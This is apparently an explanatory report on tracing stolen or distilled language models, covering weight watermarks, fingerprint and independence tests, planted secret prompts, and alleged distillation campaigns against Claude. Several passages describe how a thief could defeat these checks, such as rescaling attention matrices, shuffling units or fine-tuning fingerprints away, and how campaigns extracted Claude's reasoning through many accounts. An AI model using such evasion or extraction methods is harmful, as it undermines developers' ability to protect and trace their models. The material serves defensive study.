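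A thief can alter a model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains it further, often on a narrower subject. Pruning removes parts of it, and quantisation rounds the weights to save space. Merging combines the weights with another model's, as hobbyists did after the NovelAI leak. Permutation rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. A test that works well after one of these changes may fail completely after another.

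### A watermark that gives time and place

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that records when and where a particular copy of a model was in use, such as the data centre. If that copy turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the watermark to learn which site to investigate.

The message is 128 bits long. An error-correcting code called BCH(511,447) adds check bits, so that the owner can still read the message if some bits come out wrong. The owner then spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model, moving each weight up or down by a small amount:

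change to each weight = 6σ/√R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how widely they vary, and R is the number of weights chosen. With 10,000 weights, each one moves by only 0.06σ, which is far too little to notice. But the owner knows which weights moved and in which direction, and can add up all the small changes:

- the changes add up to 10,000 × 0.06σ = 600σ
- the weights' ordinary variation adds up to about √10,000 × σ = 100σ

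The signal is then about six times as strong as the noise. To protect the watermark from fine-tuning, Brown and colleagues use a batch of ordinary text to estimate the direction in which further training would push the weights, and they keep the watermark at right angles to that direction. Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, once the weights and text were loaded.

They then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the bits came out wrong, and the code recovered the whole message. These two results are not quite consistent if all 511 bits were in the weights. The code has 511 − 447 = 64 check bits and, at this length, needs nine of them for each error it corrects, so it can reliably correct seven errors. That is 1.4% of 511 bits, whereas an error rate just under 3% would mean 15 errors.

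The actual error rate may have been well below 3%, or Brown and colleagues may have stored only part of the code. The message fills 128 of the 447 places, and if the decoder treats the other 319 as blank, only 192 bits have to go into the weights. An error rate below 3% would then mean at most five errors, which the code can correct.

The larger weakness is that the test was mild. Developers have fine-tuned open models on hundreds of billions of tokens, several hundred thousand times as many as in this experiment. Brown and colleagues also did not test whether someone who knows about the watermark could deliberately remove it. A thief with copies from two sites could compare them, as colluding customers can.

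### The spread of values in each layer

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI proposed a very simple test for recognising a model whose owner never added a watermark. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer has a part called attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. Attention uses four large tables of weights, known as the query, key, value and output matrices.

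In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of each of the four matrices in every layer. The values for each matrix, from the first layer to the last, form a curve. They put the curves on a common scale, stretch the shorter ones if the models have different numbers of layers, and then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

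The experiment compared twelve models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. For most pairs, the correlation between the two models' curves was between 0.3 and 0.7. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of a Llama model had almost exactly the same curves as the original, and so did two community versions of a Qwen model. The resemblance also survived "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a larger one made up of many experts and trains it further.

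Permutation doesn't affect a standard deviation, and rounding should hardly change it. Yoon and colleagues did not test pruned or merged models or give an error rate, and they warn that the method may be unreliable below a billion parameters. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report error rates on LeaFBench, a collection of models for comparing such tests. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the method caught 99.2% of related pairs.

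That result comes from models that nobody had tried to disguise. A thief could multiply a layer's query matrix by some factor and divide its key matrix by the same factor, which usually leaves the model's answers unchanged. Using a different factor in each layer would distort the curves with almost no effort.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Huawei published its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, HonestAGI posted its paper on GitHub, claiming that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025)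 reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had licensed and labelled that code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The copyright notice is weak evidence about the weights because a developer can train a new model with another company's code.

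The accusers were hard to assess. The paper lists six authors but no university or company, and zhangxinyue reports that the person behind the GitHub post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Somebody soon deleted the analysis from GitHub. Some of the coverage also came from an interested party. The South China Morning Post article *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* notes that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

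Later work gives reasons to doubt that a correlation of 0.927 proves one model was derived from another. Zhang and Goldstein trained small models from different random starting points on the same data and found similar patterns in their attention matrices, even though the weights were unrelated. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed the range to natural variation among models with similar training. Each curve has only one point per layer, usually a few dozen, so two smooth curves can resemble each other by coincidence.

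But Yoon and colleagues also found a close match in the feed-forward matrices, which belong to a different part of each layer, so a shared training recipe would have to explain both matches. Two Qwen models they compared in the same way differed considerably.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could rerun the numbers in this case, and that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in their own comparison, where they list it as a model of unclear origin and say that their method is not meant for making direct accusations. HonestAGI's evidence justified an independent examination, but not its further suggestion that Huawei had fabricated its technical report.

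### Testing for a shared random start

Before training starts, a program fills a new model with random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed tests that calculate how likely the observed resemblance between two models would be if they had started from separate sets of random numbers. A correlation alone doesn't show how often unrelated models would look equally alike.

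Each layer contains thousands of small calculating elements, called hidden units, stored in a numbered order. The order is arbitrary, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. Unit 5 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model than to resemble that model's unit 900. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 5 still resembles the original unit 5.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the positions of the paired units agree. With five units there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible pairings, so unrelated models would match perfectly about once in 120 comparisons. With thousands of units, even a moderately good match is practically impossible by chance.

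Zhu and colleagues use this agreement to calculate a p-value, the probability that two independently started models would agree at least that well. They then combine the p-values from all layers. The combined p-value is exact under their assumptions about training, whatever text the models learned from.

The experiments covered 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which makes 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. For the original Llama 2 and its descendants, the values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could represent normally. One descendant was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For four unrelated models compared with Llama 2, the p-values from the two main tests ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

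The same method confirmed Mensch's account of the leaked Mistral model. Comparing miqu with Llama 2 gave another p-value too small to represent, while the p-values for two unrelated models of the same size were 0.57 and 0.54.

A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for models that someone may have disguised. In many models, each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate results, which come from separate sets of weights. The test pairs up the two models' units using one set of results, then using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. A thief who shuffles one set of weights must shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working properly, so the pairings still agree for a copy.

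This version has no exact guarantee, but the 141 unrelated pairs gave values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. All the related pairs gave values too small to represent. To imitate a determined thief, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned Llama 2 and, one layer at a time, replaced the hidden units with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still recognised every layer.

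The test also works on pruned models. Meta made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had kept. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models in almost the same way on the same data, but from different random numbers. At four points during training, the test gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.81. None was close to the p-values for related models, but 0.027 would count as a match under the 5% threshold common in other sciences, so an owner should use a much stricter threshold.

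Zhang and Goldstein calculate p-values from a different part of the model, the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each token. They find the rotation that best fits one model's embeddings to the other's. If one model descends from the other, this rotation barely changes the numbers or only reorders them, while for unrelated models the rotation looks random.

This test made no errors on LeaFBench. It also recognised models after Zhang and Goldstein had added enough random noise to reduce their scores on a multiple-choice exam to the level of guessing. However, a thief can hide the match from the basic test by arbitrarily rotating the embeddings, and the examiner then has to analyse the other weights too.

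Even a tiny p-value shows only that two models share an origin. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot show whether one model was made from the other or both were made from a third. Mistral made miqu from Llama 2, so a test against miqu would also flag models that other people had legitimately made from Llama 2. An owner who built on an open model needs something that identifies their own version, such as a watermark added afterwards.

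### Following the computation through the layers

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, describe a test that compares how two models process the same text. A model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer changes that list. Tang and colleagues give both models the same 200 short texts and take three measurements at each layer, using the last token of each text:

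- how much the layer changes the list, relative to the list's size
- how far this relative change differs from that of the previous layer
- how far the list has moved in total since the start

If the list has a geometric length of 10 and a layer moves it by 2, the relative change is 0.2. If the relative change in the next layer is 0.3, the second measurement there is the difference, 0.1. At each layer, the method subtracts the average over all 200 texts, so the comparison is based on how the model's response varies from text to text. A final similarity score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

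The experiment covered 56 models from seven families, with the base and instruction-trained versions in each family as possible sources. This produced 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and the test classified all of them correctly. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs scored 0.248.

Older tests did worse on the same models. One compares the weights directly, position by position, and missed 8.3% of the related pairs it could handle. Another compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under permutation, and missed 6.1%. The scores below, all from Tang and colleagues, show where these tests fail:

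| What happened to the model | Direct comparison | Matrix products | Path through the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 fine-tuned into Llemma | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.9995 |
| Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 |
| OLMo-2-7B quantised | Not possible | 0.007 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of permutation | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Three models merged into EvoLLM-JP | 0.999 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.80–0.81 |

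Three other tests compare the models' internal lists of numbers instead of the changes between those lists. They caught every related pair but wrongly matched between 71% and 100% of the unrelated ones. REEF, a method from 2025, did worst. Tang and colleagues showed that its similarity measure can give 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers.

A known correction brings that score down to 0.001, but it doesn't fix the method. Seven unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, probably because models learn similar things from similar text. REEF looks better on LeaFBench, where it caught 63.4% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Much of the difference is probably due to Tang and colleagues' fixed threshold of 0.5, which almost any two trained models exceed.

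Their own perfect result also needs some caution. If the 672 unrelated pairs were independent, finding no false alarms would put the true false-alarm rate below about 0.45% with 95% confidence. But the pairs come from only seven families, which allow just 21 pairings of different families, so they provide less evidence than 672 independent pairs would. Even a rate of 0.45% would be far too high for searching millions of hosted models.

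Tang and colleagues also simulated a thief who knows how the test works but not which texts the owner will use. They fine-tuned two models to score as low as possible on a different set of 200 texts. The scores on those texts quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, but the scores on the owner's texts stayed above 0.5. More aggressive fine-tuning mostly damaged the models. The owner therefore has to keep the texts secret until the test, or pick new ones once the suspect file is available.

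Picking texts late could also let a dishonest owner search for inputs that make an unrelated model look stolen. *SELF* (2025) demonstrated this on HuRef, the older test based on matrix products. It tried many combinations of tokens and kept the most successful, which made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama 2. *SELF* did not attack Tang and colleagues' method, which came later. Still, for any test that depends on inputs, it makes sense for the owner to commit to them in advance with a dated hash, or for a neutral examiner to pick them at random.

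### Working out what went into a merged model

If someone mixes a stolen model with others, the owner may want to know how much of the result is theirs. The modelDNA tool of Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate this, because most merging methods come close to taking a weighted average of each number. Suppose a particular weight is 0.20 in the stolen model, 0.10 in the other model and 0.13 in the merged one. The stolen model's share is then 30%:

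0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.13

The tool estimates each model's share of the merge by finding the best fit to about half a million sampled weights, since other changes may have affected any single weight. People usually merge models that descend from the same base, so the models are almost identical. Comparing each model's differences from the base, instead of its full weights, makes the contributions easier to separate.

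Monarch-7B's developer had reported merging three other models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%. The tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still labelled the case ambiguous, because two of the source models were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The user also has to supply a list of possible source models, and if the true one is missing, the tool can assign its share to a more distantly related model.

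The tool's main purpose is to identify a model's parent. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a file of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. In a trial with real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. A trial of that size can only show that the false positive rate is probably below about 3%. The tool handles some quantised files well but cannot fully read others, and it gives no verdict when there is too little evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

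### Someone must already have the suspect file

All of these tests require the suspect's weights. The owner can download them if the thief or one of the thief's customers publishes the model, and the police may find them on a seized server. A court might also order a company to give them to an examiner. None of the tests can locate a copy that a thief keeps on private machines.

The examiner also needs information about the owner's model, which the owner may be reluctant to share. Some methods reduce this problem by using a small record of the model, which takes up less than 0.3 megabytes in Tang and colleagues' method and about 1.5 megabytes in modelDNA. An owner could deposit this record with a neutral party before any theft, and the examiner would then need full access only to the suspect model.

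These tests cannot detect distillation, even when the examiner has the model's weights. A distilled model starts from different random numbers than the original, so Zhu and colleagues' tests correctly treat the two as independent. If a model is distilled, or is stolen and offered only as an online service, the owner has to look for evidence in its answers.

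## Recognising a stolen or imitated model from its answers

An owner who cannot get a suspect model's weights may still be able to ask the model questions. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case from 2024, when a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. The team had built it from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without saying so. The Chinese developers had taught their model to read characters on ancient bamboo strips, using scans they had never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too and made the same mistakes, and the team withdrew it.

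Researchers call this a black-box test because the examiner sees only the model's answers. The Chinese developers were lucky to have taught their model something so unusual. Most owners would have to plant such a trait before the theft.

### Secret prompts

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method for planting a fingerprint in a model. The owner prepares ten prompts, each containing a random string of characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and the model's own list of tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten are paired with the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner adds 50 ordinary questions and answers, so that the model doesn't get worse at other tasks, and trains the model on all 60 examples. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this took less than a minute on one A100 chip. To test a suspect model,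 the owner sends it the ten prompts and counts how many times it gives the planted reply.

The experiments covered 11 models. The most durable version of the fingerprint survived every round of fine-tuning, but checking for it requires part of the suspected model's weights. With the first version that could be checked from answers alone, only 32% to 44% of the prompts still drew the reply after fine-tuning on ten of the 11 models. Rewriting the prompts as a conversation and training the model only on the reply raised this to 100% in 11 of 12 further tests and 75% in the other.

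Four marked models produced 8,000 sentences without any particular prompt, and the reply appeared by accident in only one. Prompts that resembled the secret ones triggered it more often, and did so 36% of the time in one model.

A secret prompt may also work only once, because the test reveals it to whoever runs the suspect model. In the earlier study that gave the formula for false positives, Nasery and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant many more secret prompts. They write ordinary-looking prompts and rank the words the model might produce next by probability. They skip the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The reply is unusual but still makes sense, so the model needs little retraining to learn it.

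Researchers put 24,576 such pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of quality. An owner who used 100 new pairs in each test could run 245 tests.

### Memorised and forgotten text

A model memorises some of the text it trained on, and its owner can use this as a fingerprint without needing a secret reply. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news items, and fine-tunes a second copy, the reference model, on 1,000 other texts from the same collection.

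To test a suspect, the owner makes ten altered versions of each text by replacing some of its words with similar ones. The owner then looks up how probable the suspect model considers each version. A model that has memorised a text gives the exact wording a noticeably higher probability than the altered versions. Some phrases are common everywhere, so the owner subtracts the result for the reference model:

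gap = log-probability of the text − average log-probability of its altered versions

signal = gap in the suspect model − gap in the reference model

Xu and colleagues reverse the first subtraction, which makes sense if the numbers measure error instead of probability. Suppose the suspect model gives a news item a log-probability of −40 and its altered versions −52 on average, a gap of 12. If the gap in the reference model is 7, the signal is 12 − 7 = 5. The test takes 100 × 11 = 1,100 measurements. The owner also tries texts that the model has never seen and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of them pass.

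On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the test recognised 97% to 100% of the memorised texts. The 5% false positive rate applies to single texts, so the test would wrongly recognise about five of the 100 texts in an unrelated model. If the results for each text are independent, it would wrongly recognise 15 or more only about once in 7,000 tests. A score of 15% is therefore strong evidence against a single suspect model, but an owner who tested two million hosted models could expect about 270 wrong matches with scores of 15% or more.

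EverTracer needs the probabilities of individual tokens as well as the answers. Xu and colleagues say that many commercial services provide these probabilities, but a thief who sets up a service has no reason to.

*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model forget certain answers. GPT-4 writes 500 plain questions with specific answers. The owner's model answers each one three times, and the owner keeps the 100 questions it answers most confidently. The owner then trains the model further to make those answers extremely unlikely, using 900 ordinary examples to preserve the rest of its knowledge. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the same 100 questions. A question counts towards a match if the probability of the original answer is below one in a thousand or, when the owner sees only text, if the reply shares practically no wording with that answer.

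All 100 questions counted as matches in the marked models, and average accuracy on 18 standard tests fell only from 64.0% to 63.1%. Xu and colleagues used unmarked models to help choose the thresholds, and they report practically no false positives. The text-only version still seems risky because a model that refused to answer or replied in another language would also share no wording with the original.

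*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, also needs only text. It trains the model on more than 300 stories about two invented families with six members. The owner then gives a suspect model the first half of each story and measures how closely its continuation follows the real one. A score of 50% means that the model continues these stories no better than unfamiliar texts. The marked models scored 100%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%.

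### After fine-tuning and merging

The table compares how well the four fingerprints survived. The first three rows give the share of prompts or texts that still worked. KinGuard's row gives its score, and a score of about 50% means no fingerprint. Cells with two figures for a merge show results from two ways of merging.

| Fingerprint | Unchanged model | After fine-tuning | Merged, 50% marked model | Merged, 10% marked model |
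|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 0–100% | 87.5% or 100% | 0% or 62.5% |
| EverTracer | 97–100% | 15–98% | Still recognisable | Still recognisable |
| ForgetMark | 100% | 18–87% | 100% | 2% or 100% |
| KinGuard | 100% | 62–100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

EverTracer and ForgetMark report much worse results for Instructional Fingerprinting than the original study did. After fine-tuning, the fingerprint had vanished from both Llama models, although it mostly survived in a Mistral model. The way it was planted may explain some of the difference. ForgetMark planted every fingerprint with LoRA, a light form of training that adds a few new weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged, and the original study had found that fingerprints planted this way are easier to erase.

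EverTracer did better with one set of texts than with the other. With short summaries of BBC articles, it still recognised 82% to 98% of the texts in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models, but only 15% in the other one.

Fewer of ForgetMark's questions work after longer fine-tuning. About 85% still worked after 1,000 steps and about 20% after 20,000, because further training gradually brought the forgotten answers back. The tests of EverTracer and KinGuard used 6,000 to 52,000 examples and at most two passes through them, far less training than a well-funded thief could do. With more training, their marks might fade in the same way. A KinGuard score of 62% is already close to the 55% that an unmarked model scores.

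*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that a watermark appearing only in answers on chosen topics survives better. The owner looks for a statistical pattern across many answers instead of a fixed reply. The watermark remained in all three test models after fine-tuning on French conversations, while the same fine-tuning removed most or all of an Instructional Fingerprinting mark.

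None of these results involves a thief determined to hide the model's origin. Nasery and colleagues studied one who has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the owner's secrets. They tested ten methods, including Instructional Fingerprinting and their own method with 24,576 pairs. The thief could largely or wholly avoid recognition by all ten while keeping the model almost as useful to its customers. They did not test EverTracer, which needs token probabilities, or the two methods from 2026.

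A fingerprint is most useful against people who don't expect one or don't look for it, such as customers who break a licence. A suspect model may still be a copy even if it fails to give the secret replies.

### Comparing many ordinary answers

An owner who planted no identifying mark in the model can compare a suspect model's ordinary answers with the original's. A single answer proves little because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares whole sets of answers.

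They take 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and ask each model to continue every fragment about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. That gives roughly 250 answers per model. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. They then average these counts within each model's answers and between the two models:

distance = average within A + average within B − 2 × average between A and B

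Suppose two answers from model A agree in 14 positions on average, and so do two from model B. If A and B are the same model, an answer from A should also agree with one from B in about 14 positions, so the distance should be about 14 + 14 − 2 × 14 = 0. If they agree in only 11, the distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 6. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation 1,000 times with two sets of answers from the original model.

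At a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected that a model had been rounded or watermarked in a median of 77.4% of cases across the changes tried. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. In a comparison of 13 models, the test always told two models apart, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it separated about three-quarters of the time.

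This sensitivity is a drawback for an owner looking for a stolen copy. If a thief fine-tunes the model slightly, the test would classify it as "different", just as it would an unrelated model. The distance between models helps a little, since models from the same family were usually close together. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's models, were not close.

*DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect model. The examiner generates about 100 more answers to each prompt from a copy of the original model, then ranks all the answers, including the suspect's, by how probable they are under that copy. If the suspect is the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers keep falling near the top or the bottom, it is probably a different or altered model.

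### Why distillation leaves so little to find

A laboratory that distils someone else's model trains a new model, called the student, on answers the owner sends out, and never receives the original model's file. The student has its own weights and may differ in size and design, so comparing the two models' weights does not reveal the imitation.

Most planted fingerprints fail too. The student learns a secret reply only if the laboratory happens to send the secret prompt to the original model, called the teacher, and the laboratory has no reason to send a prompt made of random Chinese characters followed by "FINGERPRINT". Only traits that show up in the teacher's ordinary answers are likely to pass to the student.

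Some of these traits are easy to notice but weak as evidence. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but by then the web contained a lot of text copied from ChatGPT, and any model trained on web pages might do the same.

A watermark is better evidence because it follows a secret pattern that an innocent laboratory is unlikely to reproduce. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that such training can be detected even when only 5% of the student's training text is watermarked. The chance that an innocent model would give so strong a result was less than one in 100,000.

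Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the inherited watermark from student models, and that the least noticeable watermarks took far more examples to learn. Leyi Pan and colleagues (2025) showed that people who know they are copying from a watermarked model can remove the watermark and keep most of what the student has learned. The owner also has to watermark its answers to every customer, including honest ones, before the copying starts.

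Traits can even pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This effect might have served as a hidden mark for identifying copies, but it disappeared when the two models came from different base models, as they normally would if a rival did the copying.

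### The campaigns against Claude

Developers have so far had more success spotting distillation in their own logs than in the finished student model. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of only about 670 each. A single request, such as one to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

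DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in a synchronised pattern and shared payment methods. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, producing text that is valuable for training another model to reason. Others had it grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic linked another campaign to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later found that the campaign's timing matched the company's published product plans.

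Anthropic closed accounts, built software to recognise these patterns, and shared technical details with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types of account the campaigns had exploited most. It said it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

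The next set of figures was much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the numbers for individual companies, which the table sets beside those from February:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
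|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, but without a comparable figure |

Alibaba's exchanges came from just over 3,500 accounts, an average of about 43,000 each. Every account added the same instruction to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat them as a single operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). A more careful operator would presumably have varied the wording.

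The increase could mean that the copying grew, that Anthropic became better at finding it, or both. Either way, closing accounts in February did not deter the laboratories. But Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because it found the defences too strong, and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

A provider may not be able to see which laboratory is copying its model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* says that SenseTime, another company in the report, allegedly bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data dealers. When a laboratory buys transcripts this way, the provider's logs lead only to the dealer's account.

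The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of design changes and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI has separately said that it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

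Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the evidence is in the developers' own logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It says distillation undermines those limits. The logs are good evidence that somebody asked Claude a great many questions for some reason other than wanting to know the answers, but weaker evidence of how much the models trained on those answers improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures also don't show how common distillation is among Chinese companies generally.

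### What governments did in 2026

Distillation is legal in itself, which limits what a government can do about it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes meetings in Chengdu in July at which American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no definite commitment. The article also carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into industry with Beijing's encouragement.

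On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms may supply only with a licence. The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their joint advisory on 8 September. According to Exame, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the list over distillation. Before that, the administration had held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, although a committee of several departments had approved the listing in 2025 on wider security grounds, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

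The developers' own measures may have had more effect. In October, Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to extract by limiting customers' ability to edit a conversation's history, CTB with Zhou Zhou reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that such measures are likely to affect some Chinese laboratories fairly soon, because these laboratories use other models' answers mainly to refine their own models between major releases.

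### Checking public services

A stolen model could be running behind a public service under another name. Outsiders have shown that they can check whether a service runs the model it advertises, at least when that model's weights are public. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that each claimed to offer one of four Llama models. They compared each service's answers with answers from the weights Meta had published.

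Eleven of the 31 services gave answers significantly different from the real model's. With a false positive rate of 1%, chance alone would produce about 0.3 such results. All of Perplexity's services failed, and some services were further from the real model than an entirely different model would be. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. Checking a service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

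A failed test doesn't show that a company cheated its customers, because the company may have rounded the weights to save money or made a mistake in its software. Only two of the nine companies had announced changes that could affect the answers.

In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of a more serious substitution, secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that seemed to be mostly in Singapore and Japan, and used the exchanges as training material. Anthropic found this in its own logs. Outsiders might also have caught it by comparing the service's answers with those from Kimi's published weights, but only if Moonshot had forwarded enough of their test prompts.

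If Moonshot had been running a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines, Anthropic's logs would not have recorded its use. Anthropic would have had to suspect that Moonshot's model, Kimi, was a copy and test it from outside. It could have compared Kimi's answers with Claude's or, if it had planted secret prompts in Claude in advance, tried them on Kimi.

### Scanning the internet for model servers

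Some people put a model online without meaning to. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, answers requests only from its own computer unless the user changes a setting. Many users change it and forget to add a password. In September 2025 the security group Cisco Talos searched Shodan, an index of devices connected to the internet, and found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. About a fifth had a model ready to answer anyone. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that a much longer search had found about 175,000 exposed machines in 130 countries.

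A model's owner could use the same approach to look for stolen weights, although these searches were not looking for them and the servers mostly ran well-known open models such as Llama and Qwen. An exposed Ollama server lists its models' names and file sizes. The operator chooses the names, so they prove nothing, but the sizes would help. Few of these machines could hold a one-terabyte model, so the owner could start with those that list very large files.

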